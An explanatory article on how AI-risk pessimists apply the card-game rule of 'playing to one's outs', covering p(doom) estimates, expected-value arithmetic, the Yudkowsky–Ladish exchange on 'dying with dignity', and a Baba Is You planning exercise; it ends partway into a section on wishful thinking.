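# Playing to one's outs under pessimistic estimates of AI risk

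## What an out is and how the idea is applied to AI risk

Playing to one's outs is a rule from card games for making decisions from a losing position. An out is a development that could still happen and would let the losing side win if it was ready for it. Someone who plays to their outs chooses each action for its effect in the situations where they can still win, however improbable. Since 2022, some people who work on AI risk have used the rule to decide what to work on, because they expect AI development to end in catastrophe.

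The catastrophe pessimists fear is usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly all such work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Pessimists mainly fear that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one.

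### Outs in poker and Magic

Suppose a Texas hold'em player has two spades in hand, two of the four cards on the table are spades, and one card is still to come. Another spade would make a flush. Nine of the deck's 13 spades are left among the 46 cards the player hasn't seen, so the player has nine outs and a 19.6% chance of making the flush. Even in poker the count can be uncertain, because a card that improves a hand is an out only if the improved hand beats the opponent's. In some positions a player has nine certain outs and up to nine more that depend on the opponent's hidden cards.

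In Magic: The Gathering, a game in which players build their own decks and try to reduce each other's life total to zero, the idea is more about planning than counting. Wizards of the Coast (2015), the game's publisher, gives the example of a losing player who can recover only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that removes the creatures from the board. The player can carry on normally or act as though the card were certain to come next turn, keeping one creature in hand and giving up another to block an attack. If the card doesn't come, the player loses either way. If it does, a player who carried on normally has few life points left and will probably still lose, while one who prepared has more life and a spare creature and will probably win. So "it costs you nothing to play to your out", whether the deck holds four copies of the card or one.

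The standard example comes from a 2006 professional tournament in Honolulu, which Davis describes in *Playing From Behind*. Craig Jones was losing his semifinal, with six life to his opponent's seven. He held Char, a spell that does four damage to its target and two to its caster. The natural play was to kill the opponent's best creature. That would have kept Jones alive a little longer, but he would then have needed several good draws in a row while his opponent drew nothing useful. Instead, Jones took the next attack, which left him on three life, and then cast Char at his opponent, leaving the opponent on three and himself on one. Only a Lightning Helix on the next draw could save him, and he drew it. Davis reckons that the card fails to come more than 90% of the time, but that the play was right because the alternative needed even more luck. It was right only because Jones had no better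 option, and Davis tells players to take the safer play whenever they have one.

Some positions have no outs. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a player who can only do damage with a spell that deals three, facing an opponent who has eight life left and will win in two turns. The player needs three copies of the spell but will draw at most two more cards in time, so nothing the player does can change the result.

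### How the phrase reached AI risk

In April 2022 Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* in reply to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had called humanity's defeat close to certain and suggested that people judge their work by how much it raised the log-odds of survival, an attitude he called "dying with dignity". Ladish found the name depressing. The alternative, "play to your outs", came from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, in which Rose pointed out that Magic players already had a strategy for games they were likely to lose.

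Ladish applies the rule from Magic to AI risk nearly unchanged. In the game, a player who is far behind should work out which draws, or which failures by the opponent, would leave a chance of winning, and plan for one of them. Limiting the damage and collecting small gains is tempting but almost always fails. For AI risk, the rule means keeping to strategies that have some chance of success and being ready if an opportunity comes up. Ladish thinks the strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mood differs. A Magic player with long odds knows that most ways the game could continue end in a loss, but keeps paying attention.

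One large difference between Magic and AI risk is that a Magic player built the deck and knows what is in it, while nobody has a list like that for AI. Ladish therefore expects that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. The search could be for alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented people who could do the research, or policies that would gain time and ease the race between developers. Ladish also says that the rule does not justify picking one clever, improbable scheme and assuming that it will succeed. In the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one participant admitted to knowing of no outs and was working on things that an out might require.

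### How pessimistic the estimates are

People in the field often summarise their expectations as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, warns that "doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people use it only for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Scribner's collected estimates range from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate) and 10–25% (Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist). Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers all such figures wild guesses and thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one.

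Estimates of how much time is left also differ. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has stopped saving for retirement.

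Panels of forecasters give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so they are not directly comparable with Amodei's. A 2023 survey did include severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median AI researcher in that survey answered 5% and the mean answer was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high answers.

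"Pessimistic" therefore covers people in different positions. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20% finds the situation frightening but still expects humanity to come through. That person is like a card player who is ahead, whom Wizards of the Coast advises to find the opponent's outs and close them off. Soares considers catastrophe the mainline, meaning the most likely course of events, and the rule about outs is meant for people in his position. Both kinds of pessimist can still use the same arithmetic.

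### The arithmetic

A world, in this kind of reasoning, is one complete way the facts might turn out, given what people know now. In one world alignment is easy and ordinary engineering takes care of it. In another it is so hard that no realistic effort would be enough. Somebody who is considering a project doesn't know which world is the actual one, and so has to average over them:

gain = the sum, over all worlds, of P(world) × [P(success with the project in that world) − P(success without it in that world)]

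"Success" means avoiding the catastrophe. "Without it" means the same people do whatever they would otherwise have done, so the term in brackets can be negative if a project pulls good researchers away from useful work. The probabilities of the worlds are fixed in the formula because the project can change what happens inside a world but not which world is the real one.

If the project makes no difference in a world, the brackets come to zero and that world adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is. So it can be sound to plan for unlikely worlds. Suppose that two projects make a difference only in winnable worlds, meaning worlds in which effort that people could realistically make would turn catastrophe into survival. Each project's gain is then the probability of a winnable world multiplied by what the project achieves there. That probability is the same for both projects, so whether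 it is 50% or 1%, the project that does better in winnable worlds is better overall. A planner can therefore pretend that the world is winnable, as the Magic player does with End Hostilities.

The shortcut stops working when a project also affects other worlds. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 20% to easy worlds, where humanity would very probably survive without the project, 10% to winnable worlds and 70% to hopeless ones. The project raises the chance of success in winnable worlds by 10 percentage points, but it also does some harm in easy worlds, perhaps by souring relations between developers and governments that would otherwise have cooperated well enough. The table shows the gain for two sizes of that harm.

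| World | Probability | Effect, mild harm | Contribution | Effect, worse harm | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 20% | −3 points | −0.6 | −6 points | −1.2 |
| Winnable | 10% | +10 points | +1.0 | +10 points | +1.0 |
| Hopeless | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | **+0.4** | | **−0.2** |

The project raises humanity's overall chance of survival by 0.4 points with the mild harm and lowers it by 0.2 points with the worse harm. A planner who thinks only about winnable worlds sees a gain of 10 points in both cases and cannot tell the good project from the bad one. The project breaks even at a harm of five points, because easy worlds are twice as likely as winnable ones. So a planner may ignore a world only if the project does no harm there, which is true of the 70% of worlds that are hopeless but not of the 20% that are easy.

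The claim that preparing for End Hostilities "costs you nothing" depends on the same condition. It holds because the example contains no easy world, in which the player could win without drawing the card. One commenter under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that if one of your outs is that the next few turns will go less badly than you fear, then nearly every way of staking the game on a particular draw is worse than ordinary good play.

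Whether the project is worthwhile also depends on how pessimistic the planner is. Suppose 10 points of probability move from easy worlds to hopeless ones, so that the split is 10, 10 and 80. The more harmful version of the project now gains 0.4 points instead of losing 0.2, even though its effects within each world are the same. Two people can therefore agree on everything a drastic plan would do and still disagree about whether to carry it out, because one of them sees less chance of a good outcome for the plan to ruin.

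The formula counts only survival. That is reasonable in a card game, where any win is better than any loss. Another commenter in the same discussion observed that, outside a game, a painful measure may be worth taking if it improves humanity's chances by two percentage points but not if it improves them by 0.02 percentage points. The probability of a winnable world cancelled out when the planner was choosing between two projects, but it matters here because it determines how much people should be willing to sacrifice.

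### Where AI differs from cards

A card player knows which cards are outs, but nobody knows what the outs are for AI risk. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and people may have thought of only a small share of the outs that exist. Overlooking outs is the easier mistake to make. A person who commits everything to the one out they can see may ruin others they never noticed, while believing that they are playing to their outs. Several people who do this separately, each with a different out in mind, can also get in one another's way.

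When a losing Magic player can't find any outs because the position is too tangled, Wizards of the Coast recommends complicating it further, so that more unexpected things can happen. That is poor advice for AI, where more chaos could just as easily remove chances as create them. A commenter on Ladish's post offered a better comparison from programming, where people who don't know where the bugs are can tidy up the code. Such work helps a little in many scenarios and rarely does harm.

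The other difference is that nobody can calculate a p(doom) the way a poker player calculates 19.6% from the composition of a deck, where anyone who checks will get the same figure. Hinton, whose own number is among the most quoted, told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford explains why the usual remedy fails here. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, which is of little use when the prediction is that everyone will be dead. Tetlock is now involved in a project that has AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters as well, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe the outcomes of these forecasts, and a forecaster's record on them might help in judging the larger risk. The same AI forecasters put the chance that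 AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

Even a reliable p(doom) would not settle what to do, because it combines worlds that effort could save with worlds that it could not. Suppose two people both expect catastrophe with 80% probability if nobody intervenes. One divides the 80% into 10% winnable and 70% hopeless, as in the table, and should reject the more harmful version of the project. The other divides it into 40% winnable and 40% hopeless, and by the same formula should expect that version to gain 2.8 points.

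## Yudkowsky's warning against hopeful assumptions and the reply to it

Ladish was answering a post that Yudkowsky published on the online forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. In it, Yudkowsky warned people who expect to lose not to plan as though some hopeful assumption were true. He and Ladish agree about most of the arithmetic but differ over how people will apply it.

### Preparing for a miracle

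Yudkowsky had already expressed the idea in September 2021, in a chat with invited and mostly anonymous participants. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When one participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he could dictate it, he said he didn't know. He saw no way to win through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for a miracle that proved some part of his model of the situation wrong, and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. He said this probably meant "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", because people who were doing better in the course of events they expected would also be better able to take advantage of a surprise.

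His example was a team of trustworthy people who could run fairly large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. Almost any lucky discovery about alignment would take time to turn into a working system, and rivals could copy whatever leaked in the meantime. If developers became secretive only once a system was obviously about to reach AGI, most of what a rival needed would already be public. A closed team would therefore be useful in nearly every world where a miracle happened, and Yudkowsky wanted to assemble one before he knew what the miracle was.

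Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a positive model violation, an unforeseen way in which reality turns out to be easier than one's model predicted. Such a miracle need not be extremely unlikely. In another discussion that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether the chance of being saved by a miracle was above or below 10%. Yudkowsky said below, but largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

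The April post turned this into an attitude, "dying with dignity", and measured dignity in bits. Each doubling of the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving) counts as one bit. Going from a 1-in-100,000 chance of survival to 2-in-100,000 therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. The point was to give people something they could achieve when nothing they did would visibly change the probability of survival.

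One reader showed that using the log-odds scale leads to bad decisions about gambles. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival amounts to a 0.55% chance, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the two log-odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would turn the coin toss down. Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should maximise the probability itself, and that he meant the log-odds as a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities. Similarly, a gambler with many bets still to come stakes a fraction of the bankroll each time, and refuses to bet all of it on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it.

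Because of the date, readers argued about how much of the post was serious. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that it contained two jokes: the title, which announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the final answer, in which Yudkowsky assures an imaginary reader that the post is an April Fool's joke. The rest was his real opinion, apart from loose expressions such as a 0% chance of survival. Ladish had heard him say nearly all of it at other times. Some people at MIRI were less pessimistic. In a survey about a year earlier, the five researchers who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

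### What surviving worlds look like

Suppose someone has a clever scheme for saving the world, and others have strong arguments that it will almost certainly fail. The schemer uses the Magic player's shortcut and replies that if the critics are right, everyone will die anyway. All the expected utility (the value of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) therefore lies in worlds where the scheme can work, the schemer argues, so it makes sense to act as though it will.

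Yudkowsky thinks the schemer is wrong about how humanity would survive. He expects that in most worlds where it does, people kept facing the facts and improving their poor chances until something unforeseen went their way, and they then had the resources and clear heads to use it. Such surprises do happen, but the particular one that a scheme requires is much less likely than a favorable surprise of any kind.

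Suppose there are 20 possible surprises, each with a 1% chance, and at most one will happen. A project built around one of them might raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points if that surprise comes, so it adds 0.3 points overall. General preparation might add only three points, but if it adds them whichever surprise comes, it adds 0.6 points overall. General preparation is better here because there are many possible surprises and the same preparation is useful for most of them. With only five surprises, it would add 0.15 points, and the specialised project would be better.

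Yudkowsky doesn't expect to be rescued. He points out that when people are badly wrong about rocketry, the rocket blows up earlier than they feared and in a way they hadn't foreseen, rather than going exactly where they wanted on half the fuel. His own plan therefore also depends on an improbable event, and in that respect he is closer to the schemer than he sounds. But he doesn't specify the event, so he has no reason to change his picture of the present. He has to read new experiments accurately to recognise good news of any kind, while someone who has staked everything on alignment being easy is tempted to read each experiment as good news.

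People can also search for surprises without counting on one. Akash and Thomas did this as an exercise in *Possible miracles*. After spending many hours studying ways alignment could fail, Akash deliberately did the opposite and listed where a miracle might come from.

### Stacked assumptions

People who make one hopeful assumption tend to make more. Each time they run into another unpleasant fact, they reason that if it's true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it isn't. Yudkowsky calls these assumptions comfortable improbabilities, and says that people usually don't notice they are making them, let alone keep count.

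The table shows the probability that several assumptions are all true when each has a 30% chance on its own. In the middle column, the assumptions are independent. In the right-hand column, they support one another, so each further assumption has a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold.

| Number of assumptions | All true, if independent | All true, if they support one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
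| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 7.2% |

A project that depends on five independent assumptions would add only 0.12 points to the overall chance of survival, even if it added 50 points in a world where all five held. A project that needs only one of those assumptions, and adds a single point if it holds, would add 0.3 points overall.

Real assumptions are rarely independent. "The first powerful AI systems will be easy to align" and "methods that work on weak systems will keep working on strong ones" might both be true for the same underlying reason. In the table, the probability that all five assumptions are true is about 30 times as high when they support each other as when they are independent. If the five were either all true or all false, adding the later ones wouldn't lower the probability from 30%.

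Correlation can also make it less likely that all the assumptions hold. Suppose a planner assumes that AGI is far off because today's methods will stall, and also that research into the inner workings of today's neural networks will apply to AGI. If today's methods stall, AGI will probably be built in some other way and the research may be useless. Two assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being true can even be incompatible, in which case the planner is preparing for a situation that cannot occur. The chance that all the assumptions hold could therefore be higher or lower than 0.24%, and a planner has to consider how the truth of one would affect the likelihood of the others.

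Yudkowsky adds that if there were a good expected-utility argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make exactly one of them, ever. This limit isn't a theorem, because expected utility depends on the joint probability of the assumptions and what the project would achieve if they held, not on the number of assumptions in itself. Three independent assumptions at 60% each have a 21.6% chance of all holding, which is much better than a single assumption at 5%. A project that adds ten points if two independent 30% assumptions both hold has an expected gain of 0.9 points, while one that adds two points if a single 30% assumption holds has an expected gain of 0.6.

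The limit of one assumption is easier to defend as a rule of thumb. Suppose a planner can choose between two routes that are equally valuable if they work. Route A needs an assumption with a 30% chance of being true and route B needs one with a 20% chance, so the planner chooses A. Then A turns out to need a second, independent assumption, also at 30%, which lowers its chance to 9%. The planner should now switch to B, but one who has got used to treating the first assumption as true sees a 30% chance and stays with A. The limit is a crude protection against this, because a planner who needs a second assumption has to compare all the routes again. A commenter on Ladish's post remembered Yudkowsky once putting the limit at "approximately once", which suits a rule of thumb better. Raymond Arnold later used a puzzle game to try to test whether people really pile up assumptions like this.

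### Untested plans and desperate ones

Yudkowsky also thinks a plan for an untested field is usually much less likely to work than it looks. AGI has no precedent, nobody can fully test the methods before relying on them, and the target is small. He compares the field to rocket prototyping and computer security, only worse. He would give a plan that looked certain to work in theory, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance in practice. He says a plan that looks 40% likely to work has a 0% chance.

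The two figures are more consistent than they look. If "definitely" means 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and the drop to 50% divides them by 99. Dividing the odds of the plan that looks 40% likely by 99 leaves it a chance of about 0.7%. But Yudkowsky gives no track record to support so large a discount. If unforeseen problems divide the odds by five instead, the same plan still has a chance of about 12%.

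It is also unclear why the discount should apply only to hopeful plans. Rohin Shah, a more optimistic alignment researcher, told Yudkowsky in late 2021 that simple, concrete stories about the future seemed wrong and complicated ones implausible, whether they ended in safety or in doom. Yudkowsky could answer that success requires many things to go right, while failure requires only one thing to go wrong. That is true of a rocket launch. For AI, it depends on whether developers will be able to correct their mistakes before one is fatal, and Shah expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did.

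Even a much lower estimate of a scheme's chances doesn't refute its proponent, who had already admitted that it would probably fail. The stronger objection is that a failed scheme may do harm. Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do, partly because of the people who come up with them. Someone who answers every criticism with "otherwise we're doomed anyway" can't find out that the scheme is bad. Desperate schemes also take people and money away from work on the situation that seems to be real.

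In an exchange under his post, for example, a commenter suggested using propaganda to get people to shun AI researchers and halt the supply of advanced chips, to give alignment research more time. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, and how likely humanity was to survive if it gained three or six years. The commenter conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was then to do something bad and almost certainly die even if it worked. He added that it would meanwhile damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a miracle.

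Yudkowsky objects to lying for a similar reason. If people who knew the danger hid it to keep everyone calm, nobody would have grounds to believe them when hope appeared and they needed help. He also thinks pessimism makes people less tempted to break their ethical rules, because breaking them wouldn't save the world.

In the gain formula, these count as harms in worlds that humanity might otherwise have survived. Things that nobody has thought of yet would save some of those worlds, so a planner cannot list all such things and check that the scheme does not interfere with them.

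### Working on a necessary condition

Ladish accepts the warning about comfortable improbabilities, but replies that working on something unlikely is different from assuming it will happen. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. It is legitimate to start work on one that is essential to the plan, even if the others probably won't happen in time.

Suppose a plan needs four independent things, each with a 30% chance. Its chance of success is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. If somebody's work raises one of the four to 40%, the plan's chance rises to 1.08%, a gain of 0.27 points. Someone who is honest about the odds multiplies the 10-point improvement by 2.7%, the chance that the other three go right. Someone who assumes the other three will go right counts all 10 points, about 37 times the real gain. The two may be doing exactly the same work, but if a project came along that would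 add half a point to the chance of success, only the honest one would switch to it.

The work is worth more if several plans need the same thing. If three plans need it, and each also has three other requirements of its own, each with a 30% chance of being met, the gain is nearly 0.8 points. Yudkowsky used this reasoning to justify wanting a closed research team, so he and Ladish agree on this point. The work also becomes more valuable as other people succeed. In the original plan, if the chance of meeting each of the other three requirements rose to 60%, the same 10-point improvement would add about 2.2 points.

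The distinction is clearest for things that effort can change, such as whether a capable research team exists. Effort can't change whether alignment is fundamentally easy, so people can only investigate that or assume it. Calling something necessary can also disguise an assumption, because whatever a plan takes for granted is necessary for that plan. For example, a plan that relies on every AI company cooperating voluntarily doesn't become more realistic when its inventor calls that cooperation necessary.

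Later in 2022, a member of MIRI's staff drew a related distinction between research that will probably fail but would help in the world people expect (the mainline), and research that is more likely to succeed but would help only if the mainline is false. MIRI thought that both deserved some effort, but that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was relying on optimistic assumptions, such as that an AI's alignment will carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. If the mainline has a 90% chance of being true, research with a 2% chance of working there has a 1.8% chance of being useful. Research with a 10% chance of working, but only if the mainline is false, has a 1% chance of being useful.

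With other numbers, working on the less likely scenario does more good. A reader of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* imagined that AI of the current kind had a 75% chance of being the first to reach decisive power, but that one person's entire effort could raise the chance of a good outcome in that case only from 1% to 2%. That would add 0.75 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. The reader also imagined another approach to AI with only a 10% chance of getting there first, but which was easier to make safe and had hardly anyone working on it. The same effort could raise the chance of a good outcome in that case from 10% to 30%, adding two points to the overall chance.

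This reader keeps the 10% in the calculation throughout, and so isn't adopting a comfortable improbability. The weak part of the argument is the rise from 10% to 30%. The reader made up that rise for illustration, and Yudkowsky's discount for untested plans would reduce it severely.

### Objections to playing to one's outs

Many commenters on Ladish's post liked the attitude but doubted that others would apply it as carefully as he intended. Joe Collman explained that people easily overlook outs because they assume, without noticing or questioning it, that no one on Earth has found, or ever will find, an approach they have missed. Gaining time looks like an out, for instance, and many harmful ways of gaining it look reasonable to someone who has made that assumption. Collman advised anyone who adopted the phrase to imagine someone screaming at them that they do not know all their outs, until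 they had fully absorbed it.

The reply in the discussion granted that outs are very hard to find, but argued that people who don't know of a way to win will probably lose anyway. On this view, in most worlds where humanity wins, some people worked out what the outs were and played to them. In Yudkowsky's picture, the survivors were instead ready for something that nobody had foreseen. Neither view can be checked against a world that survived, but they lead people to spend their time differently. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky will spend more time building skills and teams that suit many possible surprises, while someone who agrees with the reply will spend more time looking for a particular way to win.

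The commenter who counted "things will go less badly than I fear" among the outs went further than Collman and thought the phrase "playing to one's outs" should be dropped. People can't play to their outs until they understand the position extremely well, so the advice amounts to learning more about the position. The chance that things will go less badly than feared can easily outweigh the more dramatic outs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that things are better than they look. In that case, ordinary good work succeeds 60% of the time, while a desperate gamble succeeds 20% of the time because it disrupts what was going well. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of the lucky break that the gamble needs, in which case the gamble succeeds 50% of the time and ordinary work 5%.

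Overall, ordinary work has a 6.25% chance and the gamble 4.5%, even though the gamble is ten times better in the situation it was designed for. Someone more pessimistic, who sees only a 5% chance that things are better than they look, would get 3.25% for ordinary work and 3.5% for the gamble. The objection is therefore strong against moderate pessimists but weak against people who are nearly certain of defeat, and they are the ones most likely to want the advice.

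*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* contains a case of how people with different outs could get in one another's way, which a commenter expected of any 100 people without shared leadership. A participant asked about making the public so afraid of AI research that every project became harder. Yudkowsky thought this might gain somewhere between three months and two years. If a breakthrough in alignment then came, people might be too frightened of AI to let anyone run the project that could use it. A participant replied that this might happen but was far from certain. Public fear would be an out for someone who wants delay, and it could close the out of someone who is counting on a small, trusted team. (MIRI itself has since turned to campaigning for an international halt.)

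The most serious objection concerned reckless acts. Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to one's outs is not permission to carry out bad plans. A commenter answered that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than of one that solves the problem. The post would probably do most readers good, but a few who drew the wrong conclusion could do enough harm to outweigh that.

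Ladish called this a legitimate concern but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This is limited reassurance, because Aum failed at most of what it attempted but killed more than a dozen people in its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Even a plan that fails completely can discredit everyone who shares its author's worries. Ladish was frustrated at having to discuss this at all, and compared it to writing advice on standing up to bullies and having to add that readers shouldn't murder them.

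Ladish was more worried about people who make no plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's habit of saying every plan would fail had hurt their motivation, though he didn't know how common this was. But the April post motivated at least one reader to try to solve alignment, and that reader set aside four days to see whether progress was possible.

A defender of "dignity" argued that it helps people choose between plans when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero. Comparing probabilities doesn't help then, but people may still be able to tell that one plan is saner and more serious than another. Someone else preferred Yudkowsky's phrase because a miracle may come at the last moment, when it will matter that the people in charge have already faced the likelihood of death.

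One commenter thought people could adopt the two attitudes in sequence. This person had mourned in 2017 and considered that important, but didn't want to spend every working day in that mood. The commenter thought people who had already taken in Yudkowsky's warnings might do better work if they then thought about outs. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was the wrong attitude for him, but not that his own phrase should replace it for everyone.

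## A puzzle-game exercise on planning with optimistic assumptions

Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable improbabilities is partly a psychological claim that people who can't see a way to win will assume one exists and soon forget that they assumed it. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, thought he saw this happen while trying out a planning workshop. He described it in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024).

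The workshop used Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the rules of each level appear on the board as words that the player can push. For example, walls block the player while the words "wall is stop" are lined up, but the player can walk through walls after pushing one of the words out of line. People normally learn the game by moving things around, but Arnold's participants had to work out how to solve a level without making any moves. They wrote down every step of a plan, gave each step a probability, and tried to get it all right the first time. If they didn't know how part of the level worked, Arnold advised them to make two or three guesses.

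### Nine predictions

The first three participants were junior alignment researchers, and Arnold saw them one at a time. Two were new to the game, got through the first couple of levels without much difficulty and then reached a harder one. The third had played a little before and started near where they had left off.

All three participants got stuck in the same way, though one came slightly closer than the others to learning from it. This participant studied the level, decided that it was basically impossible, and then noticed that it would be possible if some part of the game worked in a particular way. They didn't really believe that it did, but they could see no other solution, so they gave the assumption a 70% chance of being true and carried out the plan. The plan failed because the assumption was false. The level still looked impossible, so they made another assumption, which they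 considered likely only because the level seemed unsolvable without it. Having been wrong before, they eventually lowered their estimate to 60%, and were wrong again. The other two said about 70% all three times.

A drop from 70% to 60% would be reasonable for someone with a good record. If a player had made ten such assumptions in the past and seven had been true, one more failure would lower the success rate to 64% and two would lower it to 58%. But on the levels where these players were stuck, every assumption they had made to rescue a plan had been false.

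The three participants made nine predictions, and all nine were wrong. If their probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, this would happen about once in 38,000 times. Attempts at the same level aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can ruin all three. But even if each person's attempts are counted as one, the chance of three failures is only 2.7%. It is harder to say how overconfident the participants were, because even if such assumptions were true a quarter of the time, all nine would still fail about 7.5% of the time.

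Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and got similar results, including 90% confidence in a plan that didn't work. A later group of Arnold's, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One person's first plan worked. Another's failed, but that person had given it suitably low odds. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave three plans about a 50% chance each, and all three failed. That would happen one time in eight at those odds, so Bob's estimates may have been reasonable. Bob had expected surprises but still made kinds of mistakes Bob hadn't thought to worry about, even in a toy problem with plenty of time to think. Bob came away unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all.

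### What a solvable puzzle can show

Arnold was testing a workshop, which limits the exercise as evidence. He had no control group, and the participants were a handful of people willing to spend hours practising how to plan. He later admitted to some confirmation bias, since his first thought had been that this looked like what Yudkowsky complained about. His post also left out that the newcomers had planned the first levels correctly by the same method. Arnold had forgotten this when he wrote the post, and he agreed that it made the result less striking. People who return to a puzzle game also tend to resume at the level that defeated them, so an experienced player may start on an unusually hard one.

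The objection that drew the most discussion was that a Baba Is You level always has a solution. A player who has searched every possibility and found nothing that works without a certain assumption therefore has good reason to believe it. The strength of that reason depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose the player gave the assumption a 10% chance beforehand. If they would overlook a solution that doesn't need the assumption only 5% of the time, failing to find one raises the assumption's probability to 69%, close to what the participants said. If they would overlook one half the time, the probability rises only to 18%. On this account, the participants' mistake was to overrate how thoroughly they had searched.

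Nobody has guaranteed that AI risk has a solution. Suppose there is only an even chance that another way to win exists if the assumption is false. Then even the careful searcher, who overlooks 5% of solutions, should raise the probability that the assumption is true only from 10% to 17% after finding no other way to win. The commenter who raised the objection concluded that the same reasoning involves one mistake in the game and two when applied to AI. The game therefore can't show whether people make the second mistake. Another commenter replied that people who greatly overestimate how well they understand their options will do so in both settings, and suggested a better test in which some levels are impossible and players are asked for either a solution or a proof that none exists.

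Arnold had listed the guaranteed solution among the differences between puzzles and research. He added that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive than reality but still mostly easier and clearer than real scientific problems, and that a player finds out at the end whether the plan worked. His modest result is that a few capable people who were stuck and couldn't experiment badly misjudged how much of the problem they had understood.

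### Arguments over the lesson

One commenter objected to the rules of the exercise, arguing that almost no plan works the first time, however competent the planner. The commenter said that people who insist on a complete plan that works the first time will throw away useful ideas because of flaws they could have fixed after a test. The commenter thought that if a problem really allows only one attempt, people should give up on it and do something else. Another participant said that the most important thing was to get more attempts.

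Others answered that it may be impossible to test a method for aligning smarter-than-human AI without building the AI, and that there may be no easier problem available. In his instructions for the exercise, Arnold grants that working everything out in advance is usually a bad idea, and he lets people experiment freely after three serious tries. He designed the exercise for problems where feedback is slow, noisy, or too late to help. In the comments he said that two opposing views might both be urgent: that humanity gets only one critical try at alignment, and that people basically can't make progress on a remote, complex problem at the first try. He had started out closer to the first view. He now wanted researchers to build test problems as close to the final one as they can, while other training taught people to plan where feedback is poor.

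The commenter who wanted more attempts also thought the anecdotes could be used to argue against pessimism. If people reason badly about unfamiliar things, they should distrust predictions of doom as much as plans for avoiding it. One reply was that the errors in the exercise all favoured assumptions that made a plan work, so plans deserve more suspicion than predictions of doom. Another compared alignment to home-made cryptography. If a system needs all ten of its parts to be right, and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, it works 2.8% of the time.

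Like Yudkowsky's comparison with rockets, this one assumes that nobody can correct a mistake before it is fatal. Arnold didn't claim to have settled whether that is true of AI. He thought the exercise should also make people gloomier about theoretical research that tries to get the hard part of alignment right in one go. He put his own p(doom) between 10% and 90%.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

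Psychologists have studied wishful thinking with much better controls, and they find less of it than most people would expect. Overoptimism alone doesn't prove wishful thinking, because people may lack information. To test for wishful thinking, an experimenter has to change what people want while keeping everything else the same.

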